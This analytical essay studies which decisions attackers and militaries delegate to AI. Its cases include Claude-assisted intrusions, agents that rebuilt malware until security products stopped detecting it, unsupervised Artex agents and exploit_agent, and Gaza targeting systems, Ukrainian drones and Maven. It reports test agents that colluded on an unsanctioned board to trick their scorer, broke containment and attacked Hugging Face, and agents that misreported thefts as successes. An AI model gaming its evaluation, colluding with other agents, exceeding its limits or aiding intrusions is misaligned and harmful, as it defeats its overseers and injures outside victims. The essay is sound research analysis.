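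In one case the software went beyond ranking targets that the operator already knew about. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that Claude "independently identified" the relevance of the systems that control physical equipment while inside the network of a municipal water utility. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* quotes this finding and reports that Claude then investigated ways to reach those systems. Nobody seems to have told Claude to look for ways to interfere with a water supply, which is very different from stealing records, so the operation either had no limit on what it could touch or had one that did not cover those systems.

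### Russian agents that rebuilt their own tools

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that delegated whole cycles of work to AI. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. It stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

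Spies used to build a new tool themselves once defenders learned to recognise the old one. GTG-20006 handed that work to agents. Some agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's tools. When a product detected a tool, other agents modified and retested it until no product did, then prepared it for live operations. People stepped in mainly to improve the written workflows that the agents followed.

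Within this cycle, agents assessed the result, planned a change, carried it out and decided when to stop. These are four of the eight decisions, but the agents made them within a narrow job that people had defined. Anthropic reports that people still set the targets and reviewed the data theft across most of the operations in its 2026 study. It cites GTG-20006 as an example of the general trend towards autonomy, but doesn't say whether anyone approved each rebuilt tool before the group used it.

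The people in GTG-1002 supervised individual intrusions, while those in GTG-20006 supervised a workflow. Changing a workflow affects every later operation that uses it, so a person can have considerable control with a few edits. But the edits only cover situations the person anticipated, and the agent has to decide alone how to handle any others.

### What attackers ask AI to do most often

Four campaigns are a small sample, and Anthropic chose three of them because they were notable. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give a broader picture in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to the MITRE catalogue.

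Preparation was by far the most common use of AI. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop capabilities, nearly always malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or information. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (going from one machine to others inside a network). These figures don't necessarily mean that attackers delegate preparation first and decisions inside a network last.

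The percentages can't support that conclusion, because most attackers never get far enough to face the later decisions. Suppose 1,000 attackers all need malicious software, and 690 use AI to write it. Only 80 get far enough into a network to move between machines, and 65 of those use AI to do it. Across all 1,000, the rates would be 69% for writing software and 6.5% for moving between machines, as in the real study. But among attackers who faced each task, 69% would have used AI to write software and 81% to move between machines. Guru and colleagues do not report how many attackers reached each stage, so either task could have the higher rate of AI use among attackers who faced it.

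Frequent use of AI may also involve little delegation. Someone who asks for a program and then runs it by hand has decided what to build, where to use it and when, while an agent that moves through a network makes those choices itself. The catalogue doesn't capture this difference because it lists techniques and has no entry for an AI that links them without a person. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but still got the highest possible risk score because of how its framework combined them.

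Changes over time are better evidence of the order in which attackers handed tasks to AI. In the second half of the study, the use of AI to develop capabilities fell by 12%, while its use to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and to automate data theft by 6.2%. Klein told CyberScoop that attackers were copying text to and from a chatbot in March 2025, that they then used Claude Code to write scripts faster, and that by September one group had Claude running intrusions. So AI helped with preparation before it acted inside networks, although the two halves of the study cover different accounts and Anthropic's detection may have improved between them.

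In 2026 Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, published findings from logs that AI tools had left on attackers' own machines. The logs covered several companies' models. Talos sorted the activity into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and looking for vulnerabilities, but gave no percentages. The individual cases are more useful, and they vary widely in how much the software did between human sessions. The table includes the Mexican breach for comparison.

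| Operator | Sessions | AI actions | Actions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-speaking tester, possibly in part legitimate | 64 | More than 500 | About 8 |
| Mexican breach | 34 | 5,317 | About 156 |
| Chinese-speaking intruder into video and AI services | 2 | More than 4,200 | More than 2,100 |

Sessions differ in length and the logs may count actions differently, so only the very large gaps mean much. The Chinese-speaking operator usually supplied a goal, some credentials or an occasional hint, and the AI chose the steps. A French-speaking operator had approved 121 command patterns in advance, so the tool could run them without further approval. This pre-delegation is much like the rules an Aegis crew writes before switching on an automatic mode.

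Another operator, who ran a bulk email system, understood email far better than programming and left nearly all the programming to AI, often giving instructions as short as "u do it". But the operator kept the part of the assessment they could do themselves. When a report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, they recognised that the figure was implausible and made the AI look for the fault.

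### What the scores favour

| Decision | GTG-2002 | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | GTG-20006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Limits | Unknown | Person for some sensitive systems | Unknown | Unknown |
| Target choice: organisations | Person for priorities, unknown for each victim | Person | Person for the government, unknown for each agency | Person |
| Target choice: systems and data inside | Software | Mostly software | Approval only, but software at the water utility | Unknown |
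| Plan | Software, within a person's guidance | Person for the framework, software for each network | Approval only | Person for workflows, software for rebuilding tools |
| Commitment | Unknown | Person at the main gates | Unknown | Person for data theft, otherwise unknown |
| Execution | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| Assessment | Software | Software, then person | Software | Software for tools, person for stolen data |
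| Ending | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Software for the rebuilding cycle, otherwise unknown |

Command doctrine and the trading view both fit these cases well. In all four campaigns, people set the purpose and software carried out the attacks. People also handed over most of the planning and the choice of systems. The cases don't settle whether plans or targets are handed over first, which is one point where the two views differ. People chose the organisations while software planned the intrusions, as command doctrine predicts. Once inside, software also chose among many similar machines and files, as the trading view predicts, but command doctrine could explain this too if a commander approves a category and lets subordinates choose within it. The views also differ on limits and ending, the two rows with the most unknowns.

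Deadlines do not explain well why GTG-1002's operators delegated routine work to AI. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, so a delay of a day or two cannot have mattered much. Klein's estimate that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI suggests that they simply wanted to do more with the same staff. A long queue of targets could have made delay matter more than it appears, but operators with an urgent queue would probably have worked weekends.

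Deadlines and measurement explain GTG-20006's rebuilding cycle equally well. A tool stops working once defenders detect it, so there was good reason to hurry. The test is also quick and clear, because a security product either detects the tool or doesn't, and a failed attempt has almost no consequences. If the agents also perfected tools that nobody needed yet, that would favour measurement. The contrast with GTG-1002 also supports the measurement explanation, since people there had to check results for which the main evidence was Claude's own report.

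The advice view predicts that software gains real authority over targets before it carries out attacks. This was wrong about the choice of organisations, since in these campaigns people chose whom to attack and software did the attacking. A spy already has most of the information needed to choose a ministry or a drone manufacturer. The prediction was partly right inside the networks, where choosing among hundreds of servers takes a great deal of information that a spy lacks, and the Mexican operator seems to have followed the software's recommendations.

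The trading view also predicts that criminals will drop approvals before intelligence services do, because they bear fewer of the consequences of mistakes. GTG-2002 partly supports this, because the criminal let Claude set ransom sums and choose which data to steal, while the spies of GTG-1002 kept the final decisions about data. The Mexican operator is evidence against the prediction, or at least against the idea that criminals supervise less. Criminals may also delegate because they lack skill, and Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the other parts of the risk score.

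Apart from rank, time and losses, the agent's unreliability may also explain why people kept the approvals. In 2025 Claude made enough false claims that an unsupervised intrusion would often have failed, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If unreliability was the reason, people should drop the approvals as models improve, whereas better models should make little difference if people kept them because breaking in and stealing data are grave steps. By November 2026, Google was reporting that Russian-speaking hackers had run a fully automated attack with a system called exploit_agent (Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*), so for some attackers at least, the gravity of these steps was not enough reason to require a person's approval.

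## Cyber and influence campaigns in which people set only the goal

By late 2026 some attackers had stopped approving individual steps. They gave AI agents a goal and checked on their progress later. These campaigns help test the four predictions because they differ in whether software or people made the decisions about targets and commitment.

### Inside ten Artex installations

Artex is an open-source program for testing the security of computer networks. It connects language models to agents that plan tests, run tools and write up what they find. Its developer meant it for systems whose owners had agreed to a test, but criminals adopted it too. After Artex was used in attacks on South Korean banks, the developer closed the source code, but other people maintained copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control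 panels. About 90% of them first appeared after the code was removed from the software-sharing site GitHub. Some of these panels probably belong to legitimate testers, and one operator can run several.

The security company Check Point found ten installations whose owners had accidentally left their whole databases open. Its *Inside ARTEX* (2026) uses these databases to show what operators asked for and what the agents then did. This evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from people who failed to secure their own servers and may have supervised their agents just as carelessly.

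Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that in one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, 292 objectives led to 230 findings and 400,791 agent messages, or almost 1,400 messages per objective. The operator gave no further instructions after setting the goals. The person behind the Mexican breach, by contrast, typed about one instruction for every five commands. Other Artex operators mostly checked progress, asked whether the agents had got into a target yet, and occasionally changed priorities.

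It is less clear who picked the victims. Gibson calls the 292 items objectives, but *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) calls them targets. If each item named a company, a person had already chosen the victims or at least supplied a list, but if the items were broader, the agents did much of the choosing. Check Point describes the campaigns it saw as mostly opportunistic attempts to make money from cryptocurrency services, gambling sites and payment firms, so people at least chose the kinds of victim.

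The agents also made at least one serious choice by themselves when they identified and carried out a supply chain compromise, which means attacking a supplier to reach the organisations that depend on it. Such an attack can harm people unconnected to the original target. A human subordinate would need permission for a new commitment like this, but the agents treated it as one more way to reach the goal.

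### Thefts that never happened

The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, so every theft its agents reported must have been a mistake. The agents found serious weaknesses, but they sometimes took a successful response from software as proof that they had stolen money. Such a response may only mean that the software accepted a request.

This is odd, because success at theft is one of the easiest things to measure. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger, and operators can check their own balance at any time, so the feedback is as clear as a market price. But the agents relied on a more readily available signal, which showed whether a step had run, not whether it had served its purpose.

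False reports of success are a much bigger problem when real successes are rare. Suppose agents attempt 300 thefts, succeed in three, and wrongly report success in 5% of the failures. They would report about 18 successful thefts, of which about 15 never happened, even though they reported 95% of their failures correctly.

Mistakes in assessment also lead to mistakes in other decisions. An agent that wrongly thinks it has finished will stop too early on a target where it might have succeeded. The operators regularly asked the agents whether they had got in, but this gave no protection because the answers came from the same agents. The bulk-email operator in Cisco Talos's logs did better by noticing that a perfect delivery record was implausible.

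Command doctrine and the trading view both predict that people hand over assessment early, and these operators did. But the trading view also predicts that they would first have a score they could trust. They seem to have let the agents judge their own work before finding out whether the agents could judge it, perhaps because a wasted campaign cost little more than the fees for running the models. People may therefore give up assessment early through neglect, and would want it back if they looked at the results.

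Tests also show that agents have difficulty judging what they have found. The security company Tracebit ran Artex 59 times against systems that contained decoys, which exist only to reveal an intruder. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that the agents touched a decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. An unsupervised agent can therefore give an operation away within minutes, though the result doesn't show that agents are worse than people, since Tracebit sells decoys and human intruders fall for them too.

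### Who chose the victims of exploit_agent

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November 2026, describes exploit_agent, a system that watches popular web applications for security fixes, works out what each fix repairs, and attacks sites that still have the flaw, all without asking anyone's permission. Otto reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end with no person in the loop.

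Stuxnet also spread and did its damage without anyone's approval, so this case was a first only in a narrower sense. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that it was the first Google had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the attack code and breaking in. Stuxnet's makers had found the flaws and written the attack code themselves. The change was therefore mainly that software took over the planning, since fixed routines had been choosing and attacking machines for years.

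That history counts against the order based on command doctrine, in which planning is handed over before target choice. It fits the trading and deadline views better, since both put target choice first. But the older routines were not agents, and they could choose machines only because their makers had reduced the choice to a simple test.

Nobody had to name a victim of exploit_agent. Several people and organisations nevertheless helped to determine who the victims would be:

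| What had to be settled | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Which applications to watch | The builders, in advance |
| When an attack became possible | The software's maker, by publishing a fix |
| What the flaw was and how to use it | The system |
| Which sites were open to attack | Their owners, by not having installed the fix yet |
| Whether to attack a particular site | The system, under the builders' general rule |
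| What to do after getting in | Partly the builders, who had prepared scripts for it |

One of the prepared scripts removed rival attackers' access to a site, so the builders had decided in advance not to share their victims. They had also made the commitment decision for every site at once, much as a captain does by switching Aegis to its most automatic mode. Unlike the captain's rule, which depends on what a missile is doing, the exploit_agent rule depends on which software a site runs, and that has no connection with whether the site is worth attacking.

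The people running the system may also have narrowed its choice of targets. Data on their server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The data may only show where the system happened to get in, but Information Age reports that the operator seemed to be targeting these sites specifically, so a deliberate restriction is more likely. If, for example, 50,000 sites ran a flawed application and 2,000 of them were French sites of these kinds, limiting the system to those 2,000 would rule out 96% of the possible victims and leave the software to choose only among the rest.

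Time pressure explains more here than it did for the spies who worked from nine to six. Once a fix is published, attackers have to hurry, because the flaw no longer works against sites that install it. After fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, though most of them did not work. An attacker who waited for a person to review each site would lose some of them. Still, the attackers chose to work under this time pressure, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt on one website fails, so the trading view also explains their behaviour.

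In another campaign, in August 2026, software played a larger part in choosing named victims. Attackers used language models to test known flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, and to compile lists of targets. They then attacked hundreds of organisations. Information Age does not report whether anyone read the lists first. If nobody did, the models chose the victims. Even if someone did, the models still had a good deal of real authority, because a person is unlikely to know much about hundreds of unfamiliar organisations.

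### Break-ins that people began and agents finished

Attackers and agents divided the work differently in campaigns described by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In each one, the attackers first got into a vulnerable web application and then handed the attack to an agent. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reports that attackers used the agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of campaigns at more than ten between July and September 2026. The victims included government bodies, logistics companies and schools.

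These attackers decided to break in themselves but left most of the later decisions to AI agents. In one attack, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days. Another attack lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. GTG-1002's operators, by contrast, had also approved later steps, such as the final selection of stolen data.

The attackers may have kept the first step for themselves because an agent had little to add. Criminals already had ordinary programs for breaking into web applications in bulk. But every network is different on the inside, and a fixed routine soon gets stuck there. If so, agents first take over decisions that older software could not make, whatever the rank of those decisions. This is not among the four predictions, but it would explain why agents have taken over planning inside networks so quickly.

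A person may have looked at the results during the pauses in the 140-minute attack. The pauses also suggest that nobody was in a great hurry. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate case in which an attacker using autonomous agents breached a company's network within hours. Agents can make an attack fast even when the attacker has no deadline, so speed alone is poor evidence for the deadline view.

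### Influence operations

Software made the small decisions in an influence campaign well before exploit_agent appeared. In April 2025 Anthropic reported on a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media for several clients. Claude wrote material for the personas and decided when their accounts should comment, like or share. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

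The campaign served its clients' political aims, and people set up the personas. Within those limits, Claude chose which posts to respond to and had the account respond. This is what the trading view predicts, because a badly chosen "like" does almost no harm and the next decision comes a moment later. The service was also selling activity, which it could count, although the number of comments does not measure whether opinions changed.

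Since 2024 OpenAI has reported several Russian and Iranian influence operations in which people used its models as tools, for example to write and translate articles and comments. Operators may prefer to stay in charge when a mistake would do more damage to the operation. An operation might depend on three fake journalists whose names took a year to establish. If a careless article makes an editor suspicious of one of them, the editor may look into everything published under that name, and the operators could lose a third of what they have built. A service with more than 100 personas would lose much less if one were exposed.

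### A target that nobody assigned

In all these campaigns, people wanted to attack somebody, but in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into an assigned program. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, investigated at OpenAI's invitation.

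METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traces the board to one agent that had decided its task had no legitimate solution. The agents soon found a general way to cheat but mistakenly worried that an automatic scorer would fail them for using it. One agent then found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using it.

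The agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others joined to find solutions to their tasks, or shared computers and passwords. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* also reports that the attack grew out of efforts to get past the scorer.

People had set the purpose, to test hacking ability, and had chosen the programs in the test as the targets. The agents kept roughly to the goal of passing the test, and they targeted Hugging Face as a way to do so. An agent that is free to choose its plan can therefore end up choosing targets too, because the plan may include attacking somebody else. The supply chain compromise in the Artex logs happened in much the same way. Listing target choice and planning separately works only if something stops the agent from adding targets to its plan.

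These agents attacked an outside company because they pursued the score so hard, and a cap on where they could act failed to contain them. This is a problem for the trading view, which treats a clear score as a reason to trust a machine with a decision. Scores and caps are less reassuring when the agent can affect either of them, which a program that sells shares normally cannot.

Before submitting a harmful change to a private project on Hugging Face, one agent got approval from other agents on the message board, according to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong. An AI system that helped the investigators read the records treated this approval as a reason to judge the act less severely. But approval that comes only from other agents does not keep any authority with people. Some agents refused, and one declined to take part at all, reasoning,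 "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it."

Nobody delegated the choice of Hugging Face as a target, so the case is not evidence about which decisions people hand over first. It also can't show how common such choices are. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

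### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Artex cryptocurrency campaign | exploit_agent | Unit 42's campaigns | 2025 influence service | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person for the test, software for the attack |
| Limits | Unknown | Probably a person for the French focus, otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Person, but the agents broke them |
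| Target choice | Person for the kind of victim, unknown for each one | Software, within a person's rule | Unknown for organisations, software inside them | Person for the political aims, software for single posts | Software |
| Plan | Software | Software | Software after the first break-in | Person for the personas, software for their activity | Software |
| Commitment | Software | Software | Person for the first break-in, then software | Software | Software |
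| Execution | Software | Software | Person, then software | Software | Software |
| Assessment | Software | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Software |
| Ending | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Commitment is the decision that has shifted most from people to software since the campaigns that required human approval. GTG-1002's operators still made it at the main approval points, while software makes all or part of it in every column here. The advice view explains little about these cases because no one was left to approve the software's decisions, even as a formality.

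### Whether criminals let go before states

If people delegate more when they lose less from mistakes, criminals should let agents choose targets and commit to attacks before intelligence services do. The Artex operators fit this prediction well because they wanted money, had hundreds of objectives and lost little if one failed. GTG-1002, a state group, kept people in charge of the main decisions, and people working with GTG-20006's agents still chose the targets.

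Artex offers a closer comparison because states and criminals used it in the same year. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, which is linked to the Chinese state, and Onyx Sleet, which is linked to the North Korean state. They used Artex to speed up existing work, such as exploring networks and attacking passwords, so the states seem to have fitted the agents into a process that people already ran. The criminals in Check Point's ten databases more often gave it a goal and left it to run unattended.

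That evidence is suggestive but limited, because "existing work" describes what the groups used Artex for, which they could have done with or without approvals. States also differ in how much they lose from exposure. North Korean hackers steal money for their government, which already faces heavy sanctions and may lose as little from exposure as a criminal gang does.

Most spies have good reason to keep people involved, because they need to stay hidden. Google found that tools like exploit_agent sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. If an agent touches a decoy in a ministry that a spy has spent a year trying to enter, the operation may be over. A thief with 292 objectives can lose one and continue with the rest. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states still have an edge in long, targeted operations,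 while AI saves smaller criminal groups the cost of a specialist. This suggests another reason for criminals to leave the work to agents, since people who can't do the work gain little from supervising it.

Some cases point the other way. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes an operator who attacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance with an agent called Hermes in "YOLO mode", a type of setting that usually lets an agent act without confirmation. A finance ministry is a more likely target for a spy than for a thief, though the operator's identity is unclear. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports autonomous breaches with another open-source framework, Cairn, and those victims would also interest an intelligence service. Google didn't attribute exploit_agent to any group or state, so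 it can't be counted for either side.

States may also have been first to use agents for the hands-on work. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI-run operations spread from states to ordinary criminals. Criminals could still have been first to stop approving the steps. A state can build a framework early and still have staff to watch it, whereas a criminal who downloads the finished tool a year later may have neither the staff nor much reason to watch it.

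### Whether newer models simply allow more

The dates suggest a simpler explanation, that attackers of every kind may have stopped requiring human approval as soon as the models were good enough. The criminals with Artex would then differ from the spies of 2025 mainly because they came later. In September 2025, GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's results because many of them were false. In July 2026, a Check Point executive still said that the shift did not amount to fully autonomous hacking (Defense One, 2026). Four months later, Google described exploit_agent.

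Better models must be part of the reason people can now set only the goal, since no one could have expected 2023 models to achieve much if left alone with 292 objectives. They may be the main reason people can delegate planning. Exploit_agent needed models that could find a flaw and write working attack code, and people could not hand over planning until such models existed.

But two cases don't fit this explanation. The influence service let Claude decide when to comment, like or share in early 2025, months before GTG-1002's operators were approving break-ins by models from the same company. The older model had more autonomy, in work where mistakes mattered less. And the Artex operators left their agents unsupervised in late 2026 even though the agents still could not tell a theft from a polite reply. Their models were not reliable enough to make supervision unnecessary, so the operators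 must have cared less about the errors or never noticed them.

A fairer test would compare criminals and spies who use the same model in the same month, with logs of what each group approved. If the spies stop requiring approval as models become more reliable and harder to detect, that would fit both explanations, because fewer mistakes also mean smaller losses. The test could distinguish between the explanations only if spies still require approval for steps that their agents almost never get wrong. In that case, they care about how much damage a single mistake would do, so even a very good model would have to wait for permission.

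## Air and drone campaigns in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) separates AI decision-support systems from automated weapons, which can select or engage some targets themselves. Armed forces have used both in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the American Maven Smart System support decisions, while software on many Russian and Ukrainian drones steers the weapon. Most of these systems are too narrow to count as agents, although the language model inside Maven comes closer.

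### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israeli officers once needed a long investigation before they could approve killing someone at home. They had to establish that the person was a senior member of Hamas, find the address, and learn when the person was there. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the group's military wing a target of this kind, whatever their rank. This account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Tens of thousands of people qualified under the new policy, far too many to investigate one by one.

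Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and searched for them in the rest of the population. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Gospel marks buildings instead of people. It could generate targets "almost automatically", according to a +972 report quoted by Longreads (2023). A former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the army's AI systems produced about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*.

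The officers told +972 Magazine that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had picked by hand and found that roughly 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why Lavender had picked someone. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said of checking junior targets, "I had zero added value as a human". B. spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that it was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women.

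At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or about three working days for ten officers. If a proper investigation took four hours, the same list would take 148,000 hours, or about 74 years for one person.

The quick check could catch only one kind of mistake, which was marking a woman as a target. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 were women, the check would remove the 20 women and leave 80 wrongly marked men among 980 targets. The error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%. According to B., the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A man who had received a phone this way would pass the check.

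The 10% figure is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 13%, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people out of 37,000. Officers also lowered the score needed for an attack on days when they ran short of targets. This added people who resembled militants less, so the army could not assume that 90% of identifications would still be correct.

People set the limits on civilian deaths. Two officers said the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, whereas it had previously allowed none. The limit later dropped to five and then rose again. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. These limits applied to single attacks, and none of the officers described a limit on total civilian deaths.

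Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person came home. Because the number of attacks had fallen, one officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system without asking anyone. The officer said this seemed in retrospect like a serious decision, and that people at high levels did not make such decisions. So control over target choice passed to junior officers and software at the same time.

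### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejected most of this in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people officers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh civilian harm separately for each strike. It also said it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one.

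The last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, in which the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He added that people make the final decisions. The claim about independent checks is harder to judge, because a directive shows what analysts are supposed to do, while the officers were describing what happened in practice.

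Outsiders can't settle the matter. Fortune (2024) noted that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify their claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise pointed to the lack of access to the systems, and concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender and Gospel, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. B.'s account is more believable because it goes against B.'s own interest.

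If the officers are right, Gaza strongly supports the advice view. Software gained real authority over whom to kill, although people kept the formal authority and pilots still flew the aircraft. The trading view also explains part of what happened, because the army tested Lavender on a sample and then accepted a known rate of error. The army could treat a wrong choice as a small loss because it used unguided bombs on junior targets and Palestinians, not the army, suffered the harm. One officer defended saving careful checks for targets who were senior commanders, which also fits command doctrine.

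Deadlines explain less about why officers used AI to identify militants. The chance that a militant would leave home before morning gave officers a reason to hurry the attack, but not to hurry the earlier judgment that he was a militant. B. described pressure for numbers instead: "Bring us more targets."

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with their drones just before they hit. A typical attack drone carries a camera, a radio and a small bomb, and the pilot flies it by hand while watching the video. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, because the drone drops behind trees or hills and jammers are often close to the target. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. A pilot who loses the picture for that long will usually miss.

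Terminal guidance takes over for this stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good. The software stores what that part of the image looks like, finds it in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the right place in the camera's view until impact, without needing a radio link. The software can lose a vehicle in smoke or jump to a similar one nearby, and a pilot without a link can't correct it.

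Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukrainian military technology, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the number of drones needed per hit from about seven to about 1.3. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and a guided one $600, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. These rates don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may have saved the guided drones for easier targets or better pilots. But a few dozen flights would be enough to confirm a difference this large.

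A lost link is a good reason to let a drone guide itself to its target, as the deadline view predicts. The trading view also fits, since a drone is cheap and its crew soon learns whether it hit. Command doctrine delegates execution first too, so terminal guidance alone can't show which of the three explanations is right.

Fibre-optic drones are a better test of the deadline view's account of why armies delegate. By 2024 the Russian and Ukrainian armies were both flying drones that trail a thin cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The cable is heavy and limits the drone's range, but it lets the pilot steer all the way to the target. Both armies accepted these drawbacks to keep a person at the controls, so they evidently did not hand over steering just because software could do it. That supports the deadline view, though they may also use these drones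 simply because they hit more often.

The advice view fits this case poorly, because a pilot who can see a tank on the screen has at least as much information about it as the software does and chooses it without help. The pilot also commits to attacking, and software then carries out the last seconds of the attack.

### Drones that choose their own targets

At least one drone in this war, Russia's V2U, can reportedly select and attack targets without a link to an operator. Georgia Tech reports that some drones rely on AI to "acquire targets" because jamming rules out remote control. That wording is less clear, since acquiring a target can mean finding one or only locking onto one that a pilot has picked.

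Much of what is publicly known about the V2U drone comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which has examined captured ones. It has good access to the hardware and an obvious interest in making Russian weapons look reckless. The captured drones show that the onboard computer can recognise vehicles, but not how often Russian crews let it choose the target. As of late 2026, weapons that can choose their own targets are in use in Ukraine, but there is no reliable public count of the attacks in which they did so.

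If the reports are right, the V2U is stronger evidence for the deadline view than terminal guidance is. Software chooses the target and commits to the attack as well as carrying it out, because nobody can communicate with the drone. People still choose where to send it and can limit what it looks for. Such a limit prevents most of the worst mistakes on a stretch of front with many enemy vehicles and no civilians, but it would prevent far fewer in a town.

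### What Maven did in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. They relied on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe roughly this division of work:

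| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Marks possible targets in satellite and drone images | Check and correct the labels |
| Ranking | Builds lists by type of target and orders them by importance | Set the criteria and review the list |
| Matching | Proposes aircraft or weapons, ranked by factors such as distance, time and fuel | Pick one |
| Ordering | Passes on the order | Order the strike |
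| Checking | Goes through damage reports and produces a new list | Watch the results on video |

Maven put these steps on one screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving information between them by hand.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and rank the first day's targets. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An unnamed official at that agency credited them with a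 fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind either figure.

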